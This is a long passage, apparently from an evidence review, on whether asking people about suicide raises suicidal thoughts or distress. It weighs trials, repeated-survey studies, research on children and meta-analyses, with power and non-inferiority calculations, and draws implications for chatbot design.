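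English family doctors had told other researchers that young people and patients with personality disorders might be especially sensitive to being asked about suicide. Crawford and colleagues found no sign that age or a probable personality disorder changed the effect of asking, although they acknowledged that their trial was too small to show much about subgroups.

The researchers reached only 351 of the 443 patients for the second interview, a weakness that readers could easily miss. The published article's summary lists 230 patients in the group that was asked about suicide and 213 in the other, but a passage in the results reverses these numbers. In the group asked about suicide, 164 patients completed the second interview, compared with 187 in the other group. If the summary is right, 29% of the first group and 12% of the second dropped out, which would be worrying because patients upset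 by the questions may have stopped answering the phone. If the results passage is right, the rates were 23% and 19%, an unremarkable difference.

In this trial too, when a patient said that life did not feel worth living, the researcher assessed the risk further, encouraged the patient to talk to health staff or use other support they already had, and gave details of helplines. Patients in the first group got this help at the first interview if they needed it, while the others had to wait until the second. The help could have canceled out any harm from the questions. A company that cites this trial as a reason to let its chatbot ask about suicide should therefore make sure the chatbot can respond usefully when a user says yes.

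### Mood in the minutes after the questions

Two smaller trials looked for an immediate effect on mood, and they disagree.

In *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?*, Harris and Goh (2017) randomly assigned 259 people to two groups. One group of 122 answered a suicide questionnaire and a set of intensive questions about death, while the other 137 people answered questions about their quality of life. Both groups also answered questions about depression, loneliness and social support. The people who got the suicide questions ranged from not suicidal to highly suicidal. The trial was double-blind, which normally means that neither the participants nor the staff who deal with them know who is in which group. Participants would notice that they were being asked about suicide, but they could still be unaware that the trial was testing the effect of those questions.

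Harris and Goh measured mood just before and just after the questions. They found no difference between the groups, and no change in either group or among the suicidal participants (all P values were above 0.10). Depressed participants lost some of their positive mood, but this happened in both groups, so the suicide questions cannot be the whole explanation. Answering questions about loneliness may be just as dispiriting for a depressed person.

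The averages hid many individual changes in mood. Harris and Goh also counted the participants whose mood changed by more than the scale's measurement error, and found that 20% had reacted positively and 24% negatively. People were more likely to react negatively if they had depressive symptoms or felt they had little support from their families, but how suicidal they were did not predict their reaction. This suggests that the patients for clinicians to watch after such a questionnaire are those who are depressed and feel unsupported by their families, whether or not they have mentioned suicide.

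In interviews afterward, some participants also seemed to give answers they thought would make a good impression. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that simply ask people whether they minded the questions, because some may say they were fine out of politeness.

de Beurs, Ghoncheh and colleagues (2016), in *Psychological distress because of asking about suicidal thoughts*, got the less comfortable result. They gave 301 healthy students the same four questionnaires about psychological problems. One group also answered 21 items about suicidal thoughts, and the other answered 19 about quality of life. Negative mood fell in both groups over the session, but it fell significantly less among students who got the suicide items. Most students' moods did not react to them. But of the minority who became more distressed, 80% had been in the suicide group. If the groups were about the same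 size, a student who got those items was about four times as likely to finish the session feeling worse.

This effect is real, and the reassuring results of the other trials are not a reason to dismiss it. But the students rated their negative mood immediately after the suicide items, so the trial may have measured a reaction that soon passed. De Beurs and colleagues make this point and call for studies with a longer follow-up.

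The quality-of-life questions may also have cheered the other group up. In an earlier study of 129 adolescents, mood improved significantly after cheerful questions, while the drop after questions about suicidal thoughts was too small to distinguish from chance. If the same thing happened here, the pleasant questions caused some of the gap. But Harris and Goh also used quality-of-life questions and found no gap, so this explanation is only a possibility.

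De Beurs and colleagues tested for distress, not for new suicidal thoughts, which are the harm people fear from asking. Someone can feel low for a few minutes after thinking about death without coming any closer to suicide. That dip in mood still matters, and a developer who has a chatbot ask every new user 21 questions about suicide should take it into account. A single question to someone who has just written that they can't go on is a much smaller imposition, and that person is already thinking about the subject.

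### Newer trials have studied other things

There have been more trials than these four. *What's the harm in asking?*, a 2022 review, covers eight randomized trials, and its pooled results show no significant effect of asking on suicidal behavior, self-injury or distress. Still, eight is a small number of trials for a question that doctors and helplines ask every day. *Screening for and Treatment of Suicide Risk Relevant to Primary Care* (O'Connor, Gaynes and colleagues, 2013), a review for the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening, found three trials that had looked for harm from suicide screening. None had found serious harm, but the review called the evidence "very limited". A later review for the same task force, *Depression and Suicide Risk Screening*, cites a single trial of suicide screening in primary care. That trial's 443 participants and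 two-week follow-up match those of the London trial.

Most of the more recent studies no longer test the effect of asking someone about suicide once. *Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in neurology clinics, where a computer model estimated which patients were at high risk of a suicide attempt. In randomly chosen visits, the system interrupted the doctor with an on-screen alert, and in the rest it displayed the warning less intrusively. The interruptions led doctors to assess suicide risk more often.

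That result shows how to get doctors to ask, but not whether asking is safe. Doctors in both groups could question any patient they chose, so comparing the patients they questioned with those they didn't would bring back the original problem. Comparing the two kinds of alert would avoid it, but the trial covered only 596 visits, too few to reveal a difference in suicide attempts. Counts of recorded suicidal thoughts wouldn't show whether asking is safe either, because asking uncovers thoughts that would otherwise go unrecorded.

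*Asking Preadolescents About Suicide Is Not Associated With Increased Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), the newest study of possible harm, followed preteens through weekly screening, so it is more relevant to asking repeatedly than to asking once.

### What the trials measured

Only the New York and London trials measured suicidal thoughts some time after the questions. The other two measured mood within the same session. None of the four had suicide attempts as its main outcome, and none could provide useful evidence about deaths.

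Crawford and colleagues did ask about suicide attempts at the second interview. One patient, in the group that had answered questions about health and lifestyle, reported an attempt. A single case can't show whether asking about suicide makes attempts more or less likely. The researchers estimated that about three people in every thousand would harm themselves in a two-week period, and that comparing rates of self-harm properly would have required more than a million participants.

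So researchers use suicidal thoughts as a stand-in for suicide attempts. This is reasonable because a question that caused attempts would most likely do so through suicidal thoughts, and the trials would have detected a large rise in those. But most people who have suicidal thoughts never make an attempt, and a question could in principle push a few people who were already suicidal closer to acting without changing how many people have such thoughts.

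The trials also don't show whether asking about suicide saves lives. O'Connor and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to tell whether screening in primary care helps. Because the trials can only show that asking did little or no harm over a short time, the case for letting a chatbot ask about suicide has to depend on what happens after someone says yes.

The table gives the main result of each trial, with 95% intervals in brackets.

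| Trial | Participants | Suicide questions compared with | Outcome and timing | Result, questioned group first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gould and colleagues | 2,342 high school students | The same survey without them | Suicidal thoughts, two days later | 4.7% and 3.9%; odds ratio 1.2 (0.72 to 2.00) |
| Crawford and colleagues | 443 primary care patients with signs of depression | Health and lifestyle questions | Feeling that life is not worth living, 10 to 14 days later | 28.0% and 24.1%; odds ratio 1.23 (0.76 to 1.98), or 0.88 (0.66 to 1.18) after adjustment |
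| de Beurs and colleagues | 301 healthy students | Quality-of-life questions | Negative mood, same session | Fell significantly less in the questioned group |
| Harris and Goh | 259 people, some highly suicidal | Quality-of-life questions | Mood, just before and just after | No difference (P above 0.10) |

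## Does repeated questioning, or asking children, change the answer?

Researchers in the trials asked participants about suicide only once or twice. But someone in crisis may talk to the same chatbot every night for months, and a cautious chatbot might ask about suicidal thoughts each time. Effects too small to detect in a single survey could add up. If each question raised the odds of suicidal thoughts by 2%, researchers in the New York trial could not have detected the increase, but after 50 questions the odds would be 2.7 times as high (1.02^50). The effects may not add up this way, because people also get used to questions, and the tenth may bother them less than the first. Finding out would require studies that question the same people many times.

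Many researchers already ask people about suicidal thoughts repeatedly, to see how those thoughts rise and fall during a day. In a method called ecological momentary assessment, a phone or similar device prompts people, often several times a day, to report how they feel at that moment. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 such studies that included questions about suicidal thoughts or behavior. Few of the studies checked whether the questions did harm, and few had a comparison group.

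### Two weeks with and without the suicide questions

The best test is a randomized trial by Law, Furr and colleagues (2015), *Does assessing suicidality frequently and repeatedly cause harm?*, which recruited 282 adults from psychiatric clinics and the wider community. Many had borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable moods and often self-harm. For two weeks, everyone answered questions about negative psychological experiences several times a day. One randomly chosen group also answered questions about suicidal thoughts and behavior each time. The researchers then followed both groups for six months.

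Law and colleagues found little evidence that the suicide questions caused harm, even among people with borderline personality disorder. A few differences between the groups reached or approached statistical significance, but they were temporary and not robust. Because the study compared so many outcomes and dates, these differences could be due to chance, although a real but short-lived effect would look much the same. Law and colleagues still advised researchers to weigh the benefits of asking and to tell participants about possible risks.

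As in the New York and London trials, the comparison group was also asked some questions about suicide, here at the end of each week and then monthly. The trial therefore compared asking several times a day with asking once a week, which helps a developer decide how often a chatbot should ask, but not whether it should ask at all. According to Kivelä and colleagues' review, about 5% of participants, or roughly a dozen people, attempted suicide during the study and follow-up, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in attempts between the groups.

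In another study, 101 adults who had recently had active suicidal thoughts answered surveys on their phones for six weeks. They received up to 18 surveys a day on four days a week, some only minutes apart, and up to six a day on the other three. Their suicidal thoughts were no more severe on the days with more surveys, and did not get noticeably worse over an hour of repeated questions. Dropouts probably did not hide much harm, because people whose thoughts were getting worse were less likely to stop answering.

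Each person served as their own comparison, so differences between people can't explain this result. But even the lighter days had up to six surveys. If any harm came from the first few questions, or built up slowly over the six weeks, both kinds of day would look equally bad. The participants had also volunteered for a study with this many questions, which people who find the subject unbearable would probably avoid.

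### Changes that an average can hide

Some of the phone-survey results are mixed. An early study by Husky and colleagues, described in *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research*, prompted four groups five times a day for a week: people who had recently attempted suicide, people who had attempted it longer ago, people with mood disorders who had never attempted it, and healthy volunteers. Suicidal thoughts did not become more frequent, and negative mood did not get stronger. But Kivelä and colleagues' review reports that positive mood fell over the week in both groups with a past attempt. Hopelessness also fell in the group with a recent attempt.

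Positive mood may have fallen because participants were asked about dark thoughts 35 times in a week, or because they grew tired of the device. It is harder to explain why the same questions would make people both less cheerful and less hopeless. Since everyone in the study was asked the questions, we can't tell whether the questions caused either change.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, surveyed 83 outpatients with mood disorders in China three times a day, typically for two weeks. The patients' average age was 21. In the researchers' model, suicidal thoughts became slightly less severe on average over the survey period (mean slope -0.03), but the trend varied between patients (standard deviation 0.04). If the slopes follow a bell curve, suicidal thoughts were becoming more severe in slightly more than one patient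 in five.

The surveys didn't necessarily make these patients worse, because some people with mood disorders deteriorate in any two weeks. The average improvement doesn't show that the surveys helped, either. When a patient gave a high-risk answer, a member of the research team contacted them within 15 minutes, which may have done more good than the question. Two patients disliked the attention and felt that they were being monitored.

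### At-risk teenagers over two years

Mathias and colleagues (2012), in *What's the harm in asking about suicidal ideation?*, studied much less frequent questioning. They gave adolescents who had previously been psychiatric inpatients a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts every six months for up to two years. Suicidal ideation declined significantly, however the researchers analyzed it. *What do young adolescents think about taking part in longitudinal self-harm research?*, a later paper, adds that ideation fell most among those who had started with the most severe thoughts, which it suggests may mean the questions helped.

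A simpler explanation is that teenagers usually enter a psychiatric hospital when they are at their worst, so most will improve afterward whether or not anyone surveys them. Those with the highest scores also have the most room to improve. The same pattern would appear if the questionnaire had no effect, or even if it did slight harm that the recovery outweighed.

A study without a comparison group can still rule out some effects. If asking about suicide every six months made most at-risk teenagers much worse, Mathias and colleagues probably wouldn't have seen a clear decline in suicidal thoughts. Such a study can also show whether people keep answering and whether anyone reports distress. It can't show how the same people would have done without the questions, so it can't detect a small harm or demonstrate a benefit.

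Without a comparison group, a study's results can also look alarming. Kivelä and colleagues describe a study of 50 adults with borderline personality disorder in which five (10%) attempted suicide within seven days. They put the figure for high-risk groups generally at 13 to 20% over a year. The patients may have been at unusually high risk when the study began, and nobody knows how many similar patients would have attempted suicide without the surveys. Only ten of the 23 studies reported whether any attempts occurred, and none reported a death by suicide.

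### Children of about ten

The fear that asking about suicide will plant the idea seems most reasonable with young children, who may be more suggestible and may never have thought about it. But a review cited in *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, an article on the National Elf Service's mental health research blog, found that about one in 13 children under 12 experiences suicidal ideation.

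The most detailed evidence on repeated questions at this age comes from *Asking Preadolescents About Suicide Is Not Associated With Increased Suicidal Thoughts*, by Hennefield and colleagues (2026). They followed 192 children aged 8 to 12, with a mean age of 10.1, for a year. The children came from a Missouri project that had recruited depressed children aged three to six, along with peers who weren't depressed. After interviewing the children and their caregivers, the researchers sent monthly surveys to the 68 with no history of suicidal thoughts or behavior and weekly surveys to the 124 with one.

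The surveys, sent by text or email, asked whether, in the past week, the child had wished to be dead, felt that others would be better off if they were dead, or thought of killing themselves. A fourth question asked about current intent. A yes to any question counted as a positive screen. In the lower-risk group, 1.6% of surveys were positive, compared with 7% in the higher-risk group.

For the higher-risk children, the odds ratio for a positive screen was 0.99 per week, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.00. Compounded over 52 weeks, this is a fall of about 40% in the odds. Because the upper limit of 1.00 is rounded, the interval could include a rise of up to about 30% over the year. This is fairly strong evidence that children with a history of suicidal thoughts did not get much worse during a year of weekly questions, although some might have recovered faster without the questions.

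The lower-risk result is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. The odds ratio was 1.04, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.09 (p = .067), which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. How worrying that is depends on whether the ratio applies per week or per month. National Elf Service calls the unit the "survey week" but explains it as the number of times a child had answered the questions, which these children did monthly. The table shows what each reading implies over a year, assuming that the effect compounds steadily and that positive screens average 1.6%.

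| Unit of the odds ratio | Change in odds over a year, best estimate | Change in odds over a year, upper bound | Share of positive screens at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar week (52 steps) | 7.7 times | 88 times | From about 0.1% to 7% |
| Monthly survey (12 steps) | 1.6 times | 2.8 times | From about 0.9% to 2.6% |

The published odds ratio is probably per calendar week rather than per monthly survey. The children completed about three-quarters of their surveys, so the lower-risk group would have returned about 600, of which roughly ten were positive. With so few positives, an odds ratio per monthly survey would have an interval of about 0.87 to 1.25. The published interval is much narrower, and is about as wide as ten positives would give for an odds ratio per calendar week.

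The upper bound is as high as 88 because ten positive screens are too few to rule out much. It doesn't mean that monthly questions multiply a child's risk by 88. Even the best estimate, an almost eightfold rise, could result from about seven of the ten falling in the second half of the year, when an even spread would put five there. One unhappy child could account for several of them. Hennefield and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and found that the data fit no effect better. But a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible, and it doesn't narrow the interval.

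A rise could also have occurred because the children were a year older by the end, and suicidal thoughts become more common as children approach adolescence. The researchers controlled for age, but a child's age and the weeks of the study increase together, so a statistical model can do little to separate their effects. A comparison group that got no suicide questions until the end of the year would have helped, but the study had none.

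The researchers compared what happened after completed and missed surveys. Completing a survey did not predict a positive screen the next time, with odds ratios of 0.40 (0.07 to 2.19) in the lower-risk group and 0.93 (0.59 to 1.47) in the higher-risk group. The comparison is useful, but children don't skip surveys at random. Kyriakopoulos, Papadaki and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical research updates*, note that children who reported suicidal thoughts were sometimes more likely to complete later surveys. This could make answering surveys look harmful even if it had no effect.

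The study is also an imperfect test of whether asking about suicide plants the idea. The researchers had asked every child about suicidal thoughts in the opening interview, so none was new to the subject when the surveys began. The study did not track suicide attempts. According to *Preadolescent Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, which used the same group of children, the surveys also measured 11 other psychological and social factors, so any effect might not have come from the suicide questions.

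Hennefield and colleagues concluded that clinicians can screen children this age with more confidence "that the benefits outweigh the risks". The study did not measure benefits, so that judgment must rest on other research. Elsewhere, though, they wrote that they "want to be careful about claiming no risk for youth".

The evidence on children supports a chatbot asking about suicide when there is a reason to, such as a worrying remark. It is too limited to justify asking every ten-year-old every month, especially if no adult will see the answers.

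### What people say about being asked

Most participants in these studies did not mind the questions, but a minority did. The largest study of teenagers' reactions, *Adolescents' reactions to participating in ethically sensitive research* (Hasking, Tatnell and Martin, 2015), surveyed 1,973 Australian secondary school students twice, a year apart. The topics in the hour-long questionnaire included self-injury, suicidal thoughts, abuse and alcohol. About 74% of the students said they had enjoyed it, while 15% said something in it had worried or upset them.

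The students who were upset already had more psychological distress and were more likely to have thought about suicide or hurt themselves. Students who enjoyed the first questionnaire but found the second upsetting had generally deteriorated during the year, while those who found the first upsetting but enjoyed the second had improved. This suggests that students' reactions depended partly on how they were doing. It doesn't show that the questions were harmless to the students who were upset, since questions may hurt struggling students most.

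The 15% figure may be too low. Only 21% of the families the researchers approached gave permission, and the analysis left out students who missed the second survey. Some of those students may have stayed away because the first survey upset them.

Adults who already have suicidal thoughts report more mixed reactions. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, surveyed 82 of them four times a day for three weeks. On average, their mood and suicidal thoughts did not change over that time. But of the 58 who gave feedback afterward, 22% said the surveys had worsened their mood, and 22% said the surveys had improved it. About 18% said the surveys had triggered suicidal thoughts, and 10% said the surveys had made such thoughts worse. Overall, 69% called the experience positive and 9% called it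 negative.

Those percentages leave out the 24 people who gave no feedback. The share of all participants who felt worse could be anywhere from 16%, if none of those 24 did, to 45%, if all of them did. It is probably much closer to 16%, because only one person dropped out during the three weeks.

People with more borderline personality traits or post-traumatic stress disorder were more likely to say the surveys had triggered suicidal thoughts. Those who said their thoughts had gotten worse tended to have had more severe depression, anxiety and suicidal ideation at the start. Yet their ratings during the study showed no upward trend. They may have misremembered, or blamed the surveys for a bad three weeks. The ratings may also have missed distress that a survey caused if it passed within an hour or so, before the next survey.

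The surveys had up to 40 questions, including some about guilt, loneliness and hopelessness, so the suicide questions may not have been the main reason some people felt worse. All 58 people who gave feedback, including those who had felt worse, went on to another year of weekly surveys. They evidently found the surveys tolerable, though some may have continued out of duty.

Kivelä and colleagues urged participants at the start to contact the staff immediately if the study was affecting their mood. Nobody did, although 13 people later said that it had. A developer who relied on complaints to learn whether a chatbot's questions upset people would probably miss most of those who were upset, so the chatbot would have to ask them.

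## How much harm could these studies have missed?

Four teams have reviewed the research on asking about suicide, and none concluded that asking does harm. But researchers can fail to find an effect either because there isn't one or because they studied too few people. To judge which is more likely here, we need to know which studies the reviewers included and how small an effect those studies could have detected.

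### What the reviewers counted

Dazzi and colleagues used the loosest rules. They listed 13 papers from 2001 to 2013 and reported that none showed a statistically significant rise in suicidal ideation, but they did not pool the results. They describe nine of the papers, four of which tested forms of help: telephone counseling for suicidal teenagers, two schemes for phoning people after a suicide attempt, and a school prevention program. In one of the phone schemes, people who got a call a month after their attempt were less likely to attempt suicide again over 13 months (P = 0.03). That result supports phoning people after an attempt, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking about suicide.

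Of the other five papers, only the New York school trial randomly assigned some people not to be asked the questions. The London trial, the first experiment of this kind with adults, is missing from the references.

In the letter mentioned earlier, *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees* (2014), Hubbeling also objected that the studies had measured suicidal thoughts, while ethics committees worry about deaths and serious attempts. Hubbeling is right about deaths, but three of the papers did count attempts. Dazzi and colleagues replied that asking seemed more likely to reduce suicidality than to increase it. They cited three studies, but none of them can show that asking helps. Two were the phone schemes, and the third was a set of interviews without a comparison group.

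DeCou and Schumann used stricter criteria in their meta-analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017). They accepted only studies that followed people forward in time and explicitly tested for harm. Thirteen articles qualified, and the pooled effect on negative outcomes was not statistically significant. They took this as support for screening everyone, which goes further than their result, because screening could be harmless and still not help.

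In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) pooled 18 studies and reported that suicidal ideation fell slightly after people encountered suicide-related content (g = −0.13, P < 0.001). Because g is measured in standard deviations, this is a fall of 1.3 points on a questionnaire whose scores typically vary by 10 points. The odds of suicidal behavior were also lower among people who had encountered such content (odds ratio 0.714, P < 0.05). The P values imply a 95% interval no wider than −0.21 to −0.05 for ideation, and one from roughly 0.5 to just under 1 for behavior.

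The fall in ideation probably has little to do with the questions. According to National Elf Service's breakdown by study design, ideation fell only in samples where researchers measured the same people before and after. The seven samples with a comparison group (7,398 people) showed no effect on ideation. Suicidal thoughts often fade without help, which may explain the before-and-after fall. The review also reported that ideation fell nearly twice as much in adolescents as in adults, but that finding is based on 89 adolescents in a single sample.

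The result for suicidal behavior does come from studies with comparison groups, four samples totaling 5,261 people. But Blades and colleagues accepted studies that informed people about suicide or discussed it with them, as well as studies that asked about it, so a prevention program could qualify. Their largest sample had 4,133 people, far more than the 2,342 in the New York trial, and may well have been a school program. If that sample was one of the four, it supplied nearly four-fifths of the participants, and the result would mostly show that suicide prevention lessons reduce attempts.

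*What's the harm in asking?* (Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues, 2022), the latest of the four reviews, comes closest to testing the effect of a question. It covers 17 studies but pools only the eight that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-injury with people who weren't. The pooled results were reassuring, but Polihronis and colleagues wrote that more trials with a low risk of bias were needed to conclude firmly that asking does no harm.

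| Review | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dazzi and colleagues | 13 papers, including counseling and a school program | No pooled figure; no significant rise in ideation |
| DeCou and Schumann | 13 articles that explicitly tested for harm | No significant pooled effect |
| Blades and colleagues | 18 studies of questions, information or discussion | Ideation: g = −0.13; suicidal behavior: odds ratio 0.714 |
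| Polihronis and colleagues | 17 studies, 8 of them pooled | No significant effect on suicidal behavior, self-injury or distress |

These add up to 61 studies, but many must be counted more than once. Blades and colleagues searched the years 2000 to 2017, which include all the years that Dazzi and colleagues covered. Blades and colleagues also report that distress fell two days after people encountered the content, the same interval as in the New York trial.

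The evidence on ideation probably overlaps even more. If the sample of 4,133 is one of Blades and colleagues' seven samples with a comparison group, the other six had 3,265 people in total. The New York and London trials alone recruited 2,785. The four reassuring reviews are therefore not independent of each other, and most of what we know about suicidal thoughts after a single set of questions still comes from two trials.

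### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

Suppose asking people about suicide doubles the number who have suicidal thoughts, from 4 in 100 to 8 in 100. A researcher who asks 50 people and doesn't ask another 50 should expect about four cases in the first group and two in the second. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, so the researcher would probably report no significant effect, even though the question had doubled the rate.

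The London trial, *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, needed 326 patients to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of patients who felt that life was not worth living. It got results from 351. But if asking about suicide had raised the share from 30% to 35%, or by one patient in 20, a trial of that size would have had only about one chance in six of detecting it.

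The New York trial had more people but a rarer outcome. In the comparison group, 3.9% reported suicidal thoughts, and the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 6.6%. The rise would actually have to be a little larger for the trial to have that chance, because the researchers randomized whole classes, and students in the same class tend to resemble one another.

Eight small trials pooled together can detect a smaller effect than any one of them alone. But a pooled result that is "not significant" still doesn't rule out harm, just as a single trial's wouldn't. The upper end of the confidence interval matters more, because it is the largest harm that still fits the data.

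### Could the London trial show that asking is safe?

An ordinary trial tests the assumption that there is no difference between groups. A small or careless trial will usually fail to detect a difference, even if one exists. The design therefore suits a company that wants to prove its drug works, but not someone who wants to prove that a question is safe, for whom finding no difference would count as success.

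A non-inferiority trial reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that asking about suicide does not cause too much extra harm. Before the trial begins, the researchers choose a margin, the largest amount of extra harm they would accept. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference in harm between the groups. The trial shows non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies below the margin. A trial with too few people tends to fail this test because its interval is wide.

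In *Is this a non-inferiority trial?*, O'Halloran (2013) argued that the London researchers should have used this test. He wrote that because they planned to look for a rise from 30% to 45%, they seemed willing to accept any increase in risk below 50%. He also criticized them for reporting odds ratios, which obscure the size of that increase. He thought it highly likely that the data were compatible with a rate 50% higher among patients who were asked the questions.

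The published counts allow a check. At follow-up, 46 of 164 patients who had answered the suicide questions felt that life was not worth living, compared with 45 of 187 who had not. The difference is 4.0 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.280 × 0.720 / 164 + 0.241 × 0.759 / 187) = 0.047

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 5.2 points fewer to 13.2 points more. A 50% increase on the comparison group's 24.1% would be 12 points, which is inside the interval. The risk was 1.17 times as high among patients who got the questions, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.66.

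The result was close, though. The researchers had planned to detect a rise of 15 points, and the whole interval is below that, so the trial passes with a 15-point margin but fails with a 50% margin. The two margins would have been equivalent at the comparison group's expected rate, but the actual rate was lower, which made 50% a smaller rise than 15 points. This is why researchers have to fix the margin in advance and state whether it is a difference or a ratio.

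In *Authors' reply*, Crawford and Bajaj (2013) conceded that the trial was underpowered and that even a slight rise in suicidal thinking would matter. They had wanted to test whether local doctors were right to fear asking about suicide, but could not afford a trial large enough to detect a small effect, so they set out to rule out a large one. That seems a reasonable use of a limited budget, as long as readers don't take the result as ruling out a small effect too.

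Two other parts of the reply are less convincing. Crawford and Bajaj wrote that they could not calculate relative risks without having asked everyone about suicidal thoughts at the start. They would have needed those answers to count new cases, but the follow-up counts are enough to compare the groups, as was done above.

They also cited the adjusted odds ratio, whose interval of 0.66 to 1.18 would exclude a 50% increase. But the adjusted figure describes only the unemployed patients, of whom 116 completed the follow-up. A comparison within 116 people can't be more precise than the comparison among all 351, which had an interval of 0.76 to 1.98. The narrow interval is probably an artifact of the statistical model.

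To plan a non-inferiority trial, researchers can use this formula for the number of people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

Here p is the expected rate in both groups if asking has no effect, and M is the margin. The 1.96 limits to 2.5% the chance that a question whose harm equals the margin will pass the test. The 0.84 sets the chance that a harmless question will pass at 80%. With the London rate of 24.1% and a margin of 5 points, n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.241 × 0.759 / 0.05², or about 1,150 people per group.

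| Largest acceptable harm | People needed in both groups together |
|---|---|
| 15 extra patients in 100 | 255 |
| 12 extra in 100 (a 50% increase) | 400 |
| 5 extra in 100 | 2,300 |
| 2 extra in 100 | 14,300 |
| 1 extra in 100 | 57,400 |

Halving the margin quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by the square of the margin. The figures count people who complete the follow-up. If a fifth dropped out, as in London, a trial with a margin of 5 points would need to recruit about 2,900 people, six to seven times as many as the London researchers did. This fits Crawford and Bajaj's estimate that such a trial would need a sample several times larger.

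The New York trial also prompted letters, and in November 2005 *JAMA* published an exchange involving Gould and three other researchers, *Iatrogenic Risk of Screening for Youth Suicide* (Schlenger, Williams and colleagues, 2005). Like the London trial, Gould's trial did not pass the non-inferiority test. A 50% increase would take the rate of suicidal thoughts from 3.9% to 5.9%, but the interval in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* includes rates up to 7.5%. The researchers would have needed about 3,100 students to exclude a 50% increase, and more once they accounted for similarities between classmates.

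### How many people it would take to detect a rise in attempts

The difficulty is much greater for suicide attempts, because they are rare. The London researchers estimated that about 3 people in 1,000 would harm themselves in any two weeks. The formula for detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ is much like the last one:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If asking raised the rate by half, from 3 to 4.5 in 1,000, a trial would need about 52,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a rise of a quarter would take about 190,000 people, and a rise of a tenth about 1.1 million. The researchers' estimate of more than a million probably assumes a rise of a tenth. Even detecting a doubling would take about 16,000 people, more than the 13,192 in all of Blades and colleagues' studies.

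None of the 164 London patients who got the suicide questions and completed the follow-up reported an attempt, but the true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3 in 164, or 1.8%. That is six times the expected rate of self-harm, so the absence of attempts does little to rule out harm.

Deaths are even rarer. O'Connor and colleagues report a US suicide rate of 11.8 per 100,000 people in 2009. Researchers would have to follow about 1.3 million people for a year to detect a 50% increase from that rate.

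A trial could be far smaller if it studied people at high risk. If 15% of them would attempt suicide within a year, which is within the range Kivelä and colleagues gave for high-risk groups, about 3,100 people would be enough to detect a 25% relative increase. But one question is unlikely to affect attempts for a whole year, so the researchers would have to ask some people repeatedly and leave the other half unasked. Few clinicians would agree to leave people at such high risk unasked. A more realistic trial would compare frequent questions with occasional ones, as Law and colleagues did with 282 adults, but with about ten times as many people.

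### Who took part and who was there to help

A larger trial would narrow the confidence interval, but it wouldn't fix problems caused by who took part, how long the researchers followed them, or what else happened to them.

Everyone in the London trial had agreed to take part, although the researchers hid its real subject. The trial probably included few people in an acute crisis, since they are unlikely to stay on the phone to answer questions about their health and emotions. But all the patients had signs of depression, and 63% scored high enough on a general questionnaire to count as probable psychiatric cases. Blades and colleagues' review also included high-risk groups, and found no significant difference between them and lower-risk participants. The common complaint that researchers only study people who were never in danger is therefore unfair to this literature.

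The London patients who missed the second interview had started with the same average mental health score as those who attended it (5.5). They were more likely to be working or studying (60% compared with 45%), so they may have been busy. This is reassuring about the patients as a whole, but it doesn't rule out that a few stayed away because of the questions.

The researchers followed people for two weeks because observational studies suggested that any rise in suicidal thoughts would appear by then, but the study they cite examined the aftermath of a television drama. A researcher's question might take longer to have an effect, though there is no particular evidence that it does.

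Like the New York and London trials, other studies probably had help ready for people who said yes. Ethics committees had approved every study in Blades and colleagues' review, and the National Elf Service points out that studies without proper safeguards might have had different results. The committees had probably also rejected some of the riskiest proposals.

Publication bias could distort the evidence in either direction. Journals tend to prefer striking results, such as a trial showing that a routine question makes people suicidal. But many researchers in this field would welcome reassuring results, which help them get their own studies approved. Dazzi and colleagues and Blades and colleagues both end by urging ethics committees to relax or recalibrate. Blades and colleagues looked for unpublished work and found one study they could use, and de Beurs and colleagues did publish their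 uncomfortable result about mood. With only eight trials to pool, a statistical test for missing studies would have little power.

### Whether asking helps

Asking about suicide may not help, even if it does no harm. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) has not endorsed routine screening for suicide risk. Its *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2022) and *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) both give screening an "I", for insufficient evidence. This rating means the task force could not tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and it is not advice against asking.

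For young people, the task force found no studies that compared the health of those who were screened with those who weren't. It found one acceptable study, with 580 participants, of how accurately a questionnaire identifies adolescents at risk. The questionnaire identified about nine in ten of those at risk, but also flagged 40% of those who weren't.

Most of the harms on the task force's lists result from such mistakes: unnecessary referrals and treatment, labeling, anxiety and stigma. Neither list includes planting the idea of suicide. For adults, the task force adds that one large trial of a program teaching psychological skills found more self-harm among people offered it. Asking about suicide may therefore be less risky than what happens afterward.

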